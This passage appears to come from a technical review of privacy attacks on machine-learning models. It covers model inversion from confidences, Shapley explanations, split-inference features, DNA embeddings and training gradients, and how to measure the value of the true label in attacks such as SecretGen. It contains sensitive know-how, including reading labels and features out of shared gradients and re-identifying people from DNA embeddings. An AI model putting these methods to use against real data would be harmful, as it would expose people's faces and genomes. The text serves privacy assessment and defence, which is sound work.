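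Explanations can help the attacker even when the service provides none. The attacker trains a substitute classifier that produces explanations as heat maps, then trains a network to predict those maps from the target model's confidences. Feeding the predicted maps to the inversion network raised accuracy by a factor of up to 2.15. The predicted maps contain no information about the hidden picture that wasn't already in the confidences, so the gain means the plain inversion network wasn't making full use of the confidences. A weak result from such a network is therefore poor evidence that the confidences are safe to publish.

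More accurate target models did not leak more in these experiments, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that they did under GMI. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks' goals, since GMI aims for class-level recovery while their attack tries to reconstruct one particular picture.

Explanations of tabular data can be even more revealing. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs, such as age and income. In a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

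$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the model's weight and $\bar{x}_i$ the average value of that input. Anyone who knows both can solve for $x_i$. If a model adds 0.5 points per year of age, the average age is 50, and a customer's report attributes 10 points to age, the customer is 70.

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews attacks of this kind. Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values allow exact reconstruction for linear regression. Luo and colleagues tested an attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first submits their own records to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then applies this to an explanation that the service produced for somebody else.

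Oksuz and colleagues advise assessors to state who queried the model, whose record the output describes, and how the attacker got the output. Limiting queries does not stop an attacker from using a report that its owner has already shared. They also recommend comparing each attack's results with and without the explanation. Only four of the 25 studies in their review cover inversion or the inference of hidden attributes, so the evidence on these attacks is still limited.

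### Features from inside the model

In split inference, a phone runs the first layers of a network on a picture and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. The user never uploads the picture, but anyone who intercepts the features may be able to reconstruct it.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, tested this with a network that ran its first two convolutional layers on the phone. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker had white-box access and the full training data. Without a defence, the mean squared error was 0.0014 on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.0011 on new FaceScrub photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the reconstructions typically differ from the originals by about 0.04 and 0.03 per pixel, so they are close copies.

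The error on FaceScrub training photographs was 0.0012, almost the same as on new ones. The attack therefore doesn't rely on the model having memorised anything, and it exposes users as much as the people in the private data.

Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any attacker can do. Let $z$ be the features, $d$ the number of values in the picture, $\xi$ the lowest achievable mean squared error, and $H(x \mid z)$ the conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty about picture $x$ that remains once the attacker knows $z$. Then

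$$\xi \geq \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2H(x \mid z)/d}$$

The attacker's best guess is the average of all the pictures that could have produced $z$, and its error is the spread of those pictures around the average. For a given spread, a normal distribution has the highest possible entropy, so

$$H(x \mid z) \leq \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\, \xi)$$

Solving for $\xi$ gives the limit. If the features reveal one more bit about every pixel value, the minimum error that the theorem guarantees falls to a quarter of its previous value.

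The same reasoning ranks the outputs by how good a reconstruction each one allows. The model computes its confidences from the features, a service picks the top $m$ from the confidences, and the predicted class is the first of those. No step can add information about the picture, so the best possible reconstruction can only stay the same or get worse at each step. The true label isn't part of this order because the model doesn't compute it, but it can still help an attacker who has the confidences, particularly when the model's prediction is wrong.

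### DNA embeddings

Researchers sometimes share features on purpose. Large models trained on DNA turn a sequence into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that other researchers can use without seeing the sequence. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) attacked the embeddings of three such models: Evo 2, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) and DNABERT-2. The attack involves no classes, so the attacker needs no label.

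Each embedding averages the features from every position in the sequence. The average can still hold information about the order of the letters, because the features at each position also depend on its neighbours. Evo 2's embedding has 4,096 numbers, which is plenty of room to store a stretch of 25 DNA letters, since that contains at most 50 bits.

Kreuer and colleagues trained one inversion network per model on the public human reference genome and tested it on other parts of that genome. They scored each reconstruction by how many letters they would have to change, insert or delete to recover the original, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Guessing letters at their usual frequencies scored between 0.34 and 0.44. The Evo 2 network scored almost 1.00 for sequences of 15 letters and 0.67 for sequences of 100. The NTv2 network fell from 0.98 at 10 letters to 0.68 at 100. DNABERT-2 was harder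 to invert, scoring between 0.51 and 0.56 at those two lengths.

They then tested whether an attacker could use the reconstructions to identify one person among 1,000 whose DNA was already on file. The attacker had embeddings of many 25-letter stretches of that person's DNA, including both copies of each chromosome. The table shows the smallest number of stretches tested that let the attacker identify the person 99% of the time. "Variable" stretches contain a position where people commonly differ.

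| Model | Variable, position known | Random, position known | Variable, position unknown | Random, position unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 32 | 512 | 64 | 2,048 |
| NTv2 | 32 | 512 | 128 | 2,048 |
| DNABERT-2 | 256 | 4,096 | Not reached | Not reached |

DNABERT-2's reconstructions were poor, but an attacker who knew where each of 256 stretches of DNA belonged could combine the weak evidence from them to identify the victim with near certainty. A low average similarity between the reconstructions and the originals therefore doesn't prove that a release is anonymous. The attacker does need a reference collection that includes the victim. The scoring also differed slightly between known and unknown positions, so knowing the positions may not explain the whole difference in identification.

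### Training gradients

Several hospitals can train a classifier together without pooling their scans. Each computes how the model's parameters should change to better fit its own records, and shares that gradient. Gradient inversion reconstructs the records from the gradient. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a separate family of attacks because the attacker sees a gradient during training, which users of a finished classifier never receive.

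The gradient usually reveals the true label directly. With raw scores $s_j$, confidences $p_j$ and true class $y$, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -s_y + \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to the score of class $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the result is negative for the true class and positive for all the others. This holds even when the model's prediction is wrong:

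| Class | Confidence | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 417 (true class) | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| 88 (predicted class) | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| 305 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

An attacker who saw only the prediction would choose 88. The gradient points to 417.

Participants share gradients for parameters rather than scores, but the last layer makes the conversion easy. It computes $s_j = w_j \cdot a + b_j$ from the features $a$, so

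$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \left(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]\right) a$$

The attacker can read the label from the gradients with respect to the $b_j$. Adding 1 to the true class's entry in these gradients gives all the confidences, and dividing the weight gradients by them gives the features. If the layer has no $b_j$, the signs of the weight gradients still reveal the label as long as the features are never negative, which is common.

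Gradient matching can search for the label along with the image, but *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) reports that extracting the label first speeds up the reconstruction and reduces the computation. For a single record with an ordinary label, the extracted label is always correct unless the gradient is so small that it rounds to zero, so the attacker does as well as one who knew the label from the start.

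Batches are harder because participants usually average the gradient over many records. For a batch of $B$ records, of which $n_j$ belong to class $j$, the averaged gradient is

$$g_j = \bar{p}_j - \frac{n_j}{B}$$

where $\bar{p}_j$ is the average confidence in class $j$. Early in training, a model with 1,000 classes gives each a confidence of about 0.001. If $B = 8$ and $g_{417} = -0.249$, the attacker can work out that $8 \times (0.001 + 0.249) = 2$ of the records show person 417. Later on, the sign can mislead. A batch of ten with one photograph of person 88 has $n_{88}/B = 0.1$, so an average confidence of 0.15 in 88 makes the gradient positive, as if 88 were absent. The survey describes a method by Wainakh and colleagues that uses the angle of the gradient to detect which labels are present and its size to count repeats.

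Some training methods also change the labels. Mixing a photograph of 417 with one of 88 may produce a label that is 70% one person and 30% the other, and the gradient entries for both people can then be negative. Label smoothing, which assigns a little of the label to every class, can make many entries negative. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) introduces a method that recovers these altered labels, along with the features entering the last layer, and finds that doing so improves the reconstructed images.

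An assessor can therefore treat the label as known when participants share gradients for single records with ordinary labels. For batches or altered labels, it is worth running the reconstruction once with the true labels and once with the extracted ones, because errors in the extracted labels can worsen the second reconstruction.

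## Measuring the gap between attacks with and without the label

The gap is an attack's accuracy when the attacker knows the true label minus its accuracy when they don't. Subtracting scores from two different papers can give a badly wrong answer. With the centre of the face masked, Zhang and colleagues reported 82% for GMI with the true label on face.evoLVe, and Yuan and colleagues reported 55% for SecretGen without it, a difference of 27 points. When Yuan and colleagues ran GMI with the true label on their own data, it scored only 60%, so most of the 27 points had nothing to do with the label.

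### Changing only the label

A fair comparison runs SecretGen twice, once with the true label and once with a pseudo-label, and keeps everything else the same, including the random latent vectors. Whenever the pseudo-label is right, the two runs then produce the same picture, so the whole gap comes from the photographs with a wrong guess. If the attacker guesses a share $q$ of the labels correctly,

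$$\text{gap} = (1 - q)\,(a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $a_{\text{true}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the attack accuracies on the wrongly guessed photographs, with the true label and with the wrong pseudo-label. A small gap can mean that the attacker guesses well. It can also mean that the search is too weak for the right label to make much difference.

### The data, the models and the two protocols

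Yuan and colleagues tested SecretGen on two face datasets. They excluded everyone in CelebA with 25 or fewer photographs, then chose 1,000 of the remaining people for the private data. They used FaceScrub photographs of 250 people as private data and of another 250 as public data. They split the private photographs into a training set for the target model and a test set.

The CelebA experiments tested attacks on four architectures. VGG16 and ResNet152 were pretrained to recognise everyday objects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Only face.evoLVe was pretrained on faces, from MS-Celeb-1M.

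According to Wen and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on how to score reconstructions, so it matters what each score counts. Yuan and colleagues use two protocols:

- **Protocol 1** trains the evaluation model on the private training photographs and asks it to identify each reconstruction. The score is the attack accuracy used so far.
- **Protocol 2** trains a classifier on the reconstructions and tests it on real private photographs from the test set.

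The evaluation model for Protocol 1 identified 98.0% of the real test photographs correctly. Like face.evoLVe, it was pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, which may make it more likely to match face.evoLVe's reconstructions to the correct person.

### Results when each face counts separately

The table gives the Protocol 1 results for white-box attacks with the centre mask. The last column is SecretGen's result with the true label minus its result without it.

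| Private data and classifier | Inpainting | GMI with the label | SecretGen without the label | SecretGen with the label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, VGG16 | 42.3% | 56.9% | 58.4% | 63.9% | 5.5 points |
| CelebA, ResNet152 | 40.3% | 55.6% | 59.5% | 61.8% | 2.3 points |
| CelebA, face.evoLVe | 26.7% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 78.8% | 23.7 points |
| CelebA, ViT | 38.0% | 48.2% | 45.1% | 55.1% | 10.0 points |
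| FaceScrub, VGG16 | 27.4% | 39.8% | 39.6% | 45.3% | 5.7 points |

An attacker without the label beat inpainting on every classifier, by margins ranging from 7 points on ViT to 28 points on face.evoLVe. So the target models helped attackers who didn't know whose photograph they were completing.

The gap varied about tenfold between classifiers trained on the same people. VGG16 had nearly the same gap on both collections, although the attack was much less accurate on FaceScrub. With only one FaceScrub classifier, it's hard to know whether the other classifiers would also have similar gaps on both collections.

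### Does the attacker without the label do about as well?

Yuan and colleagues write in their abstract that SecretGen without the label achieves "similar performance" to attacks that have it. This is true of the comparison with GMI, where SecretGen without the label scored from 4.4 points below GMI to 3.9 points above it.

But that comparison changes two things at once. SecretGen's attacker loses the label but gains a better starting point for the search, whereas GMI in these experiments starts from a random one. The results for SecretGen with the label make it possible to separate the two effects:

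| Private data and classifier | Better starting point | Loss of the label | Net difference from GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, VGG16 | +7.0 points | −5.5 points | +1.5 points |
| CelebA, ResNet152 | +6.2 points | −2.3 points | +3.9 points |
| CelebA, face.evoLVe | +19.3 points | −23.7 points | −4.4 points |
| CelebA, ViT | +6.9 points | −10.0 points | −3.1 points |
| FaceScrub, VGG16 | +5.5 points | −5.7 points | −0.2 points |

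The label matters more for face.evoLVe than for any of the other classifiers, but GMI's 59.5% and SecretGen's 55.1% look close because two changes of about 20 points nearly cancel out. An attacker who has the label can also choose a good starting point, so GMI's result underestimates how much the label helps.

The claim of similar performance is fair for ResNet152, arguable for VGG16, and wrong for face.evoLVe. It has also aged along with GMI.

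### What attack accuracy leaves out

Attack accuracy measures whether a completion looks like the right person, but not whether it matches the photograph. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the completion falls. PSNR is nearly useless for measuring the value of the label. On VGG16, knowing the label raised PSNR from 27.96 to 28.07 decibels, a reduction in squared error of less than 3%. On ViT, knowing the label raised attack accuracy by 10 points but slightly lowered PSNR. PSNR gives every pixel equal weight, whether it shows a brick wall or an eye, so a completion can show the right person and still score poorly because the lighting is wrong.

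In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, Li, Bai and colleagues raise a different objection, that attack accuracy doesn't measure how many of the private photographs an attack recovers. If one attack recovers all five photographs in a set and another repeatedly produces the same one, both have perfect attack accuracy. They instead assign each reconstruction to the private photograph it most resembles, then score every private photograph by how close its reconstructions came. Photographs with no reconstructions score zero.

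A masked record avoids part of this problem, since the attacker makes one completion for each record and can't raise the score by repeating an easy one. But the completion of one photograph of person 417 may look more like another photograph of 417 than the original. An assessor could adapt Li and colleagues' method by comparing only the hidden region and checking which of 417's photographs the completion resembles most. All of these photographs have the same label, so if the attack gets the expression or angle right, that detail comes from the visible part or from something the model memorized about that photograph.

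### Training a classifier on the reconstructions

Protocol 2 measures a different kind of harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the reconstructions to train a face-recognition model for the private people, even if many individual pictures are wrong. These are the Protocol 2 results for the same attacks:

| Private data and classifier | Inpainting | GMI with the label | SecretGen without the label | SecretGen with the label | Gap |
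|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, VGG16 | 56.1% | 95.5% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 3.7 points |
| CelebA, ResNet152 | 71.9% | 96.5% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 2.3 points |
| CelebA, face.evoLVe | 45.5% | 94.6% | 84.1% | 96.3% | 12.2 points |
| CelebA, ViT | 38.9% | 89.3% | 63.4% | 95.0% | 31.6 points |
| FaceScrub, VGG16 | 81.8% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 3.1 points |

Most of these scores are far higher than under Protocol 1. Yuan and colleagues explain that a classifier needs only a general picture of each person's appearance, while Protocol 1 tests the detail of every completion. Suppose the attacker completes 25 photographs of each person and gets 15 right. If the mistakes are scattered, class 417 will contain 15 correct pictures and ten stray pictures of other people. The correct pictures resemble one another and the strays do not, so a classifier can still learn to recognise 417. This attack would score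 60% under Protocol 1 but could score nearly 100% under Protocol 2.

Now suppose the attacker identifies every photograph correctly for 60% of the people and always mistakes each of the others for the same wrong person. Protocol 1 still gives 60%. Protocol 2 would also give roughly 60%, because the classifier learns the wrong name for the other 40%.

Neural networks cope well with scattered labelling mistakes. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled handwritten digit, and the classifier was still more than 90% accurate. They also found that the training set has to grow as the share of correct labels falls. An attacker with about 25 masked photographs per person can't simply collect more, but the classifier in Protocol 2 has the advantage of earlier training on faces from MS-Celeb-1M.

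Some of the high scores come from the design of the test. Yuan and colleagues complete all the masked private photographs, including those in the test set, and use four fifths of the completions for training. For most test photographs, the classifier has therefore been trained on a completion with the same hair and background, usually labelled with the right name if the attack went well. It can recognise the photograph without having learned the face. An assessor should complete only the masked training photographs and keep every version of the test photographs out of the classifier's training.

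### Why a wrong pseudo-label costs more on ViT

Moving from Protocol 1 to Protocol 2 roughly halves the gap on face.evoLVe but triples it on ViT, probably because Protocol 2 labels each completion with the class that the target model predicts for it. The final search has pushed that prediction towards the pseudo-label, so a wrong pseudo-label usually gives the completion the wrong class.

Under Protocol 1, a picture with a wrong pseudo-label can still count as a success if the face looks right. This matters on ViT, where knowing the label improves the faces by only 17 points over inpainting, compared with 52 on face.evoLVe, so a wrong label probably does little damage to the face. Under Protocol 2, the same picture becomes a training example with the wrong name, however good the face is.

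The inpainting scores support this explanation. Inpainted faces looked right about equally often for ViT and ResNet152, at 38% and 40%, but classifiers trained on them scored 39% and 72%. Since inpainting doesn't steer the face towards any particular person, much of the difference presumably comes from the labels the two target models gave the pictures. ViT's mistakes may also be concentrated on particular people, which an assessor could check by counting the mistakes for each person.

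### Reading a Protocol 2 score

Both protocols have older equivalents in research on image generators, which *How good is my GAN?* (2018) calls GAN-test and GAN-train. GAN-test, like Protocol 1, trains a classifier on real pictures and tests it on generated ones. GAN-train does the reverse. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019) describes GAN-test as approximating precision (how many of the generated pictures are good) and GAN-train as approximating recall (how much of the variety in real pictures they cover).

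The natural ceiling for GAN-train is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real photographs. In SecretGen, that is about 98%, and the label-informed attacks come so close to it that their Protocol 2 scores barely differ. On face.evoLVe, knowing where to start the search raised accuracy by 19 points under Protocol 1 and by less than 2 under Protocol 2.

A percentage near the ceiling is easier to interpret as an equivalent number of real photographs. *How good is my GAN?* makes this conversion by also training classifiers on smaller and smaller sets of real pictures. If a classifier trained on the reconstructions and one trained on four real photographs per person both reached 84%, all the reconstructions of a person together would be about as useful to the attacker as four real photographs.

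Newer work usually calls this kind of measure the knowledge extraction score, a name that goes back to *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023). *Rank Matters* (2024) trains a ResNet-152 on the reconstructions and tests it on the target model's original training photographs. Testing on those photographs is reasonable for class-level recovery, where the attacker starts with nothing from them, but it would be a mistake for masked records, because each completion includes the visible part of its training photograph.

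Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, use a variant in which the classifier is trained on public data from the same classes before it is trained on the reconstructions. Its final score therefore partly reflects the earlier training. In their tests on pictures of animals and vehicles, the score tended to fall as they added more reconstructions, which they attribute to overfitting. Anyone using this variant should also report the score before training on the reconstructions, which serves the same purpose as the inpainting baseline.

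### How much of the label's benefit the attacker keeps

A gap of 10 points means one thing if the label adds 17 points to inpainting and another if it adds 52. A better measure for comparing classifiers is the share of the label's benefit that the attacker keeps without it:

$$K = \frac{A_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{inpaint}}}{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{inpaint}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the attack without the label, the attack with the label, or inpainting. $K$ is 1 if the attack is as accurate without the label as with it, and 0 if the attack without the label is only as accurate as inpainting. Yuan and colleagues do not calculate $K$, but their Protocol 1 scores for VGG16 give $K = (0.584 - 0.423)/(0.639 - 0.423) = 0.75$.

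The share also gives a rough estimate of how often the attacker guesses the label correctly. Let $q$ again be the share of correct guesses, $r$ the attack accuracy on those photographs and $w$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$A_{\text{without}} = q\,r + (1 - q)\,w$$

Suppose that the correctly guessed photographs are no easier than the others, so $r = A_{\text{with}}$, and that a wrong label does exactly as well as inpainting, so $w = A_{\text{inpaint}}$. Subtracting $A_{\text{inpaint}}$ from both sides gives

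$$A_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{inpaint}} = q\,(A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{inpaint}})$$

and therefore $K = q$.

If wrong labels do worse than inpainting, the attacker must have guessed correctly more often than $K$ to reach the same score. In the extreme case where a wrong label always produces the wrong face, $w = 0$ and $q = A_{\text{without}}/A_{\text{with}}$. This gives a range for each classifier:

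| Private data and classifier | Share kept ($K$) | Implied share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.91 |
| CelebA, ResNet152 | 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| CelebA, face.evoLVe | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| CelebA, ViT | 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| FaceScrub, VGG16 | 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.87 |

Yuan and colleagues plotted the label predictor's actual accuracy on 3,200 photographs. The predictor was less accurate on face.evoLVe than on VGG16 or ResNet152, which fits the table. The plot's scale for face.evoLVe runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the predictor was right at most about half the time. That is close to $K$ but at or just below the bottom of the range. With the larger, T-shaped mask, the scale ends at 0.25 and $K$ is 0.27. The choice of photographs doesn't explain the difference, because the attack was about as accurate on these 3,200 as overall.

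One of the assumptions must therefore be slightly wrong. If the predictor was right exactly half the time and wrong labels matched inpainting, the attack must have succeeded on 84% of the correctly guessed photographs, compared with 79% of all photographs when the attacker had the label. That is plausible, since a photograph that gives away the person's identity may also be easier to complete. Alternatively, wrong labels may have done a little better than inpainting, perhaps because the predictor often picked somebody who looks similar. Either way, there is little sign that wrong labels did much worse than inpainting on this classifier, even though the search steered the face towards the wrong person.

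The share is also more useful than the gap for predicting the effect of a stronger attack. Suppose a modern search raised the label-informed score on face.evoLVe from 79% to 95%, but the attacker guessed labels no better than before. With $K$ still at 0.55, the score without the label would rise to about 64%, and the gap would widen from 24 to 31 points. Better searches mostly benefit attackers who already know the label, so an attacker who doesn't know it needs a better predictor.

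The label predictor's accuracy depends on how long the classifier was trained, as well as on its architecture. Yuan and colleagues trained a VGG16 and a ResNet152 from scratch and saved each after 50, 100 and 200 passes through the data. Between the first and last versions, the classifiers' accuracy stayed almost the same, at about 75% for VGG16 and 68% for ResNet152, but the label predictor became more accurate. Two versions of a classifier can therefore have similar accuracy but reveal different amounts to an attacker who doesn't know the label, so the assessor should test the exact version that the developer plans to release.

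### Which inpainting baseline to use

The white-box inpainting scores depend partly on the target model, not just on public data. For inpainting, Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of generator as for the attack, with a diversity loss based on the target model's features. When they used the public face-recognition network's features instead, inpainting with the centre mask scored 21.6%, compared with 26.7% to 42.3% with the target model's features.

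The choice makes a large difference to the share kept, especially for ViT:

| Classifier (CelebA) | $K$ with the target model's features | $K$ without them |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ResNet152 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| face.evoLVe | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ViT | 0.42 | 0.70 |

A baseline for measuring how much the label helps should use the same generator as the attack. Otherwise, the comparison changes both the generator and the label. The derivation of $K = q$ also requires the generators to be the same. A baseline for measuring how much the model leaks to an attacker without the label should not use the target model. On VGG16, SecretGen without the label beat the same-generator baseline by 16 points and the baseline without the target model by 37.

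However, the target model may not explain the whole difference between the baselines. The four white-box scores suggest that the features used in the diversity loss also matter. Inpainting scored 38% to 42% with features from the three classifiers first trained on everyday objects, but only 27% with features from face.evoLVe, which was first trained on faces. The public network that produced the 21.6% was also trained on faces. A diversity loss based on face features rewards the generator for producing many different-looking people, so a single random completion is less likely to resemble the right one. With features meant for everyday objects, the generator may vary other things and keep producing the most likely face.

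An assessor can test this by training another generator with features from a public ImageNet classifier that was not trained on the private data. If inpainting then scores about 40%, the kind of features explains most of the difference. If it scores about 22%, the target model's features probably carry private information into the generator. Zhang and colleagues got 34% for inpainting with the centre mask from public data alone, in a different set-up, so 21.6% isn't a fixed score for this task either.

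### How precise the gap is

Yuan and colleagues report one number for each attack, without error margins. The missing margins matter little for the 24-point gap on face.evoLVe but more for the 2.3-point gap on ResNet152. They also matter for the share kept on ViT, where a one-point error in the score without the label changes $K$ by about 0.06. Shumaker and colleagues do better by running each configuration 30 times and giving 95% confidence intervals.

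Both attacks complete the same photographs, so the assessor can also compare them photograph by photograph. Suppose that out of 3,200 photographs, 200 succeed only with the label and 126 only without it. The gap is $(200 - 126)/3{,}200$, or 2.3 points, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{200 + 126}}{3{,}200} = 0.56 \text{ points}$$

Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give an uncertainty of about 1.2 points, too large to tell a gap of this size from chance with any confidence. The 0.56 figure is still somewhat too low, because photographs of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The assessor can account for this by repeatedly resampling people, keeping all of each person's photographs together, and recalculating the gap each time. To include the random variation from training the generator, the assessor has to train several generators.

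## Finding which auxiliary information closes the gap

An attacker who lacks the true label may have other useful information, such as the visible part of the photograph, a well-matched collection of public faces, or a list of people who might be in the picture. This information can lead to a better picture once the attacker has settled on a label, but it closes the gap with attacks that know the label only if it makes the attacker's guess at the label more accurate.

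To separate the two effects, an assessor can change one piece of information at a time and rerun inpainting and both versions of the attack. $K$, the share of the label's benefit that the attacker keeps, should rise if the information partly replaces the label and stay about the same if it only improves the picture. The label predictor's accuracy is a more direct measure, which the assessor can calculate because they have the true labels.

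### The visible part of the photograph

Yuan and colleagues also tested SecretGen with the T-shaped mask, which hides all the identifying features, including the mouth, which the centre mask can leave visible. The table gives the white-box results for this mask under Protocol 1, which scores each completion separately. It also gives $K$ for both masks.

| Classifier (CelebA) | Inpainting | GMI with the label | SecretGen without the label | SecretGen with the label | Gap | $K$, centre mask | $K$, T-shaped mask |
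|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16.6% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 37.7% | 6.5 points | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ResNet152 | 17.0% | 29.5% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 2.5 points | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| face.evoLVe | 12.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 69.5% | 42.1 points | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| ViT | 17.3% | 21.4% | 24.6% | 32.6% | 8.0 points | 0.42 | 0.48 |

SecretGen without the label was 21 to 28 points less accurate with the T-shaped mask than with the centre mask. On VGG16, ResNet152 and ViT, the accuracy of inpainting and of the attack with the label fell by similar amounts, so $K$ barely changed. For these classifiers, a visible mouth mainly helps the generator draw the right face. The clues to the person's identity must come mostly from elsewhere in the picture, such as the hair or the wall.

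On face.evoLVe, the attack with the true label lost 9 points, while the attack without it lost 28. The label predictor was right for at most half of the photographs with the centre mask and at most a quarter of those with the T-shaped mask. face.evoLVe probably recognised many people by their mouths.

Face recognition research confirms that the lower face carries a lot of information about identity. *MGFace* (2026) cites earlier work in which identification accuracy fell from 98.41% to 39.79% when people wore masks over the lower face. The masks themselves may have caused part of that fall, since they can cause errors in a system trained on bare faces.

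When Yuan and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the completions (Protocol 2), the larger mask widened the gap on all four target models, from 4 to 14 points on VGG16, from 2 to 6 on ResNet152, from 12 to 32 on face.evoLVe and from 32 to 39 on ViT. An assessor who tested only the centre mask would therefore underestimate how much the label matters when more of the photograph is masked.

Real masked photographs often show clothes and bodies too. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) compared a face-recognition model with one that matches whole bodies, on pictures in which clothing partly covered many of the faces. The whole-body model did better, and combining it with the face-recognition model slightly reduced its accuracy. An attacker with named reference pictures could use such a model to find the label without using the target model.

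Clothes can also help through the target model, but only if its training crops included them. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) put black boxes over the faces in test pictures and found that networks trained to identify people by their bodies had also learned to use their faces. A face classifier trained on wide crops could similarly learn to use clothes. The assessor should use the developer's training crop and enlarge the mask in steps, from the centre of the face to the whole head and then to everything except the background.

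### What the model has memorised

If the visible part contains no recognisable features, the attacker depends on links that the target model learned between people and their surroundings. Training the target model for longer seems to strengthen these links. When training increased from 50 to 200 passes through the data, the label predictor performed better against VGG16 and ResNet152, while the classifiers' accuracy barely changed. Yuan and colleagues used the same generator each time, trained without the target model, so the improvement must have come from the classifier.

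Yuan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers kept strengthening the link between background and identity after they stopped getting better at recognising people. The experiment measured label guesses rather than reconstructed images, but better guesses should lead to more faces that match the right person.

Meehan and colleagues saw the same pattern in self-supervised models. They compared how accurately two models could name the object in an image from a crop of its background. For the 20% of images with the most confident guesses, the gap between the models' accuracy grew from under 10 percentage points after 250 training passes to over 30 after 1,000. A standard check for overfitting, which compares accuracy on training images and new ones, showed no such rise. The gap on the background-crop test was only 8.9 points for an ordinary supervised classifier, so the evidence is weaker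 for the kind of model that SecretGen attacks.

It is less clear whether more training data helps. Meehan and colleagues found almost no difference in memorisation between training sets of 100,000 and 500,000 images. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the released models they tested memorised less because a larger training set helped them generalise.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also show how to find which parts of a background reveal the main object. They used software to list the objects in each background crop, then trained a simple classifier to predict the main object from the list. An assessor could do the same for people, to find out whether person 417's label can be inferred from a guitar or a garden fence. However, the reference models that Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared agreed on only about 40% of individual images, even though their overall accuracy was similar, so an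 assessor who wants to identify the photographs at risk should use several.

Photographs with unusual backgrounds can be especially exposed to membership inference attacks, which test whether a given picture was in the training set. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts. One dataset shows waterbirds mostly on water, so a classifier can use the water instead of the bird. Their classifier was right for 81% of pictures overall but only 34% in one of the groups that broke the pattern. At a false-alarm rate of about 3%, their attack was roughly ten times as successful on the most exposed group as on pictures that fitted the pattern.

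Training methods that discourage shortcuts made the classifiers more accurate on the unusual groups but didn't consistently reduce the leak, because, as Zhang, Pang and Mauw explain, the model still memorises the unusual pictures. This suggests that removing a shortcut such as 417's brick wall wouldn't stop a face classifier from memorising a single photograph of 417 on a beach.

These results may not carry over fully to a classifier that identifies 1,000 people, because the attacker in this study had the complete picture and the difference between groups depended on the number of classes. There was no difference when the model sorted satellite images into 62 classes, but one appeared when the researchers merged those classes into four.

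### Pretraining on faces

Yuan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of label guesses on face.evoLVe to less overfitting, which they trace to its pretraining on faces. This is plausible, because a network that can already tell faces apart gains less from using the background. But ViT, like VGG16 and ResNet152, was pretrained on everyday objects, and its $K$ is also low. The four classifiers differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice on the same private data, once after pretraining on objects and once after pretraining on faces.

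The gap on face.evoLVe is large mainly because the label is so useful against this classifier, and only partly because guesses are less accurate. With the T-shaped mask, SecretGen without the label scored 27% on face.evoLVe and between 25% and 32% on the other classifiers. With the label, it scored 70% on face.evoLVe and at most 38% on the others. Replacing VGG16 with face.evoLVe would give people little extra protection against an attacker without the label, and would expose them far more to an attacker who has it.

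### Gradients or confidences only

In the black-box version of SecretGen, the attacker sees the target model's confidences but not its gradients. The table gives the Protocol 1 results. Inpainting without the target model scored 21.6% with the centre mask and 8.1% with the T-shaped one.

| Classifier (CelebA) | Centre mask, without the label | Centre mask, with the label | T-shaped mask, without the label | T-shaped mask, with the label |
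|---|---|---|---|---|
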